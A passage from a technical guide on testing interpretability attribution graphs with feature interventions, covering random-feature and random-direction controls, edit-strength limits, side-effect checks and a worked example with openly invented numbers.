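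Negating the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit route and left the features for approximate size mostly intact. Negating the inputs about approximate size did the reverse. Negating the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's probability over a range of about five numbers, and negating the late feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider band.

Whether Haiku's new answers, 98 and 91, support the graph depends on how precise a prediction the experimenter makes:

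| Prediction | 98, after negating "6" | 91, after negating "9" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | Correct | Correct |
| Only the last digit changes | Correct | Correct |
| The model adds the remaining digit to itself | Correct (9+9 ends in 8) | Wrong (6+6 ends in 2) |

The middle prediction comes from the graph, and it holds both times. The doubling explanation doesn't come from the graph but is suggested by the 98. If the wrong last digits were random, at least one of the two would fit that explanation with probability 17/81, or about 21%, so a single match is very little evidence for it. Ameisen and colleagues report both answers and warn against reading much into such numerology.

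An experimenter could test doubling further by running the intervention on many sums. If the model is doubling a digit, the new answers should all be even, but 91 is already odd. The experimenter could also check whether a lookup feature for 9+9 switches on when the "6" features are negative. The graph for the original prompt gives no reason to expect this feature, because 9+9 is not part of that sum.

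### Comparing with random features

If a negative multiplier removes the original answer, the obvious question is whether unrelated features would have done the same. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets of features, with the same number in each layer as the chosen set, from outside all the groups related to the task. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for the chosen features and the second is for the random ones:

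| Prompts | Original answer disappears | New answer appears | New answer appears, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 92.8% / 83.4% | 31.4% / 4.6% | 72.8% / 0.7% |
| Book authors | 64.4% / 88.1% | 6.7% / 0% | 77.8% / 0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% / 87.4% | 23.5% / 0.5% | 41.7% / 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% / 74.4% | 4.4% / 0% | 18.9% / 1.1% |

In three of the four groups, editing random features removed the original answer more often than editing the chosen ones did, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the edited features supported it. A specific new answer is much stronger evidence, because editing random features almost never produced one.

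Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppression is easy and steering is hard. But each random run also added some features at up to 20 times their original contribution, and this may have done more damage than the suppression. Negating a few random features without adding any would probably remove the answer less often. A test like the "say _A" experiment needs this simpler comparison.

The two random figures for US capitals are also hard to reconcile. The table gives 0.7% for the best of three random sets and 4.6% for an average set, but if both were scored by the same rule, the best of three couldn't succeed less often than the average. The conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right. At 4.6% per set, the best of three could succeed on at most 13.8% of pairs at the default strength, and only if no two sets succeeded on the same pair.

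The first control matched the number and layers of the features but not their influence in the graph. In a second control, Birardi and Paulo ignored the groups and took the most influential features until their total influence equalled that of the chosen set. These features succeeded on 4.2% of US capitals and between 1.1% and 7.1% of the other groups, so high influence alone can't explain the success of the chosen features.

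An earlier version of this control made the chosen groups seem to add little, because it reused the group labels, which let the search try seven combinations of features for each state. In that smaller experiment, with Dallas as the target and 49 other states as sources, editing the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, compared with 82% for the chosen groups. When Birardi and Paulo instead edited all the features in each set together, success fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

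About 90% of the 21 most influential features already belonged to the labelled groups, so most of the difference seems to come from knowing which relevant features to leave out. The comparison now slightly favours the groups, because they still get seven attempts per state, but they also succeeded more often per attempt (30.1%, against 12.2% for the best of the influence-only sets). Extra attempts alone are not enough. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on a set of features that a person had selected and kept the seven combinations, they got no successes in 49 states, compared with 38 when the same features had the correct labels.

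Controls can also be matched on co-occurrence, as *DifFRACT* did for features in an image model. When the researchers repeated that comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features again corrected the color more often and destroyed the object less often than features that merely tend to be active together. Editing the graph's features still destroyed about a third of the objects, so an edit can outperform a control and still cause damage.

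### Comparing with random directions

Intervening with a random vector of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. Gao and colleagues used this control for steering vectors built from questions about social behaviour, in which "A" meant taboo, "B" normal and "C" expected. They kept the vector, layer, position and strength fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

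With the original letters, steering raised the score of the target label relative to another label by 4.63 after subtracting the effect of random directions. With the letters reassigned, the shift toward the old letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift toward the intended label ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Much of the original success therefore came from promoting a letter rather than the label it stood for. The random-direction control could not have revealed this, because it rules out only effects that steering in an arbitrary direction would also produce. A circuit experimenter can use the same kind of test by changing the format of the answer. Features that promote "basketball" at the end of a sentence should still promote it when it is option B in a list.

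Edits of equal length can also disturb a model very unequally. Gao and colleagues identified a small set of directions to which the letters' logits are especially sensitive, and compared vectors inside and outside it:

| Edit | Shift toward the original letter | Total change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the steering vector inside the sensitive directions | 0.207 | 0.103 |
| Random vectors inside them, same length | 0.009 | 0.091 |
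| Random vectors outside them, more than twice as long | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The total change measures how far the probabilities of the options move. Random vectors outside the sensitive directions hardly affect the model, so almost any meaningful edit will outperform them. A much better control is a random vector inside those directions, because it disturbs the output nearly as much as the steering vector does but lacks its specific effect. In a circuit test, an experimenter could choose random edits that have the same length as the edit being tested and produce a similar total change in the output.

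### Limiting the edit and checking for side effects

Testing a range of intervention strengths can reveal an effect that appears only under extreme edits. The experimenter calculates the graph's prediction for several multipliers above and below 1, including where each intermediate feature should switch off, and plots it alongside the measured logits. If the two agree near 1 but increasingly diverge further away, this suggests that the graph describes the normal computation but not the computation under strong edits.

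Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison with a linear prediction computed from the model's gradients instead of a graph. The prediction accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured effects at a strength of 0.2, but only 68% at 0.8. The average size of the effects stayed close to the prediction, so an experimenter who checked only the average would have missed most of the decline.

Capping a feature at the largest value it reaches on real text rules out success through an unnaturally strong signal. For suppression, this leaves only zeroing. In the invented example, zeroing "say _A" is predicted to lower the logit by 0.4, which is too little to change the answer but easy to detect. If nothing happens, the supernode may be incomplete, so a capped test can miss a real circuit. A capped test also can't rule out success through an unnatural combination of values that are each normal.

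An experimenter who takes activation values from a matched prompt doesn't have to choose a strength. For the acronym, they could replace "Analytics" with "Industry", record the activations of "say _A" and "say _I" on the new prompt, and copy them into the original run. If the graph is right, "DIG" should become more likely relative to "DAG". If this happens only when the experimenter multiplies the copied values, the copied features carry too little of the signal or matter less than the graph suggests.

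Suppressing a feature such as "say _A" should have little effect on features it has no path to in the graph, which may include those that mark the text as an acronym. Checking these features helps detect general damage, but only if they lie beyond the patched range. A large change in the whole output is another warning sign. In 30 of the US capital runs, Birardi and Paulo measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited outputs and found no successful swap where it was 12 or higher.

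Fixing the strength and layers in advance prevents researchers from trying different settings until one gives the result they want. Xie and Al-Moubayed calibrated the strength on one set of sentences and measured effects on another. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, after which only 6 of 15 relationships in their main test remained significant. A circuit study that tests 20 supernodes at several strengths and across a dozen layer ranges involves far more comparisons, so a few striking results are likely even if the graph is wrong.

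### A worked report for one edge

The table applies these controls to the edge from "say DA_" to the DAG logit, again with invented numbers. The experimenter edits "say _A", one step earlier, so that the model's own MLPs must produce the effect on the logit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Each unit of "say DA_" adds 0.8 to the DAG logit |
| Edited feature | "say _A", one feature at layer 13, original activation 4 |
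| New activations | 0, −4 and −20 (multipliers of 0, −1 and −5) |
| Position and layers | Last token, layers 13 and 14, because "say DA_" reads at layer 15 |
| Patching method | Constrained, with attention patterns frozen and normalization free |
| Settings fixed before the test | All of the above |
| Result that would count against the edge | At −1, a fall in the logit no larger than in the random runs |
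| Nearly guaranteed result | Input to "say DA_" falls by 0.5, 1 and 3 |
| Predicted logit changes | −0.4, −0.8 and −2.4 |
| Measured logit changes | −0.3, −0.7 and −3.1 |
| With "say DA_" held at its original activation | −0.1 at −1, and −1.2 at −5 |
| 20 random features from layer 13, edits of equal length | Between −0.2 and 0.2 at −1, and between −1.3 and 0.9 at −5 |
| Features with no path from "say _A", after layer 14 | Change by less than 3% at −1, and by up to 20% at −5 |
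| Answer | DAG at 0 and −1, a different token at −5 |
| Other end layers | Results for every range in an appendix |
| Conclusion | The results at 0 and −1 support the edge and its approximate strength. At −5, over a third of the effect bypasses "say DA_", so the changed answer adds little. |
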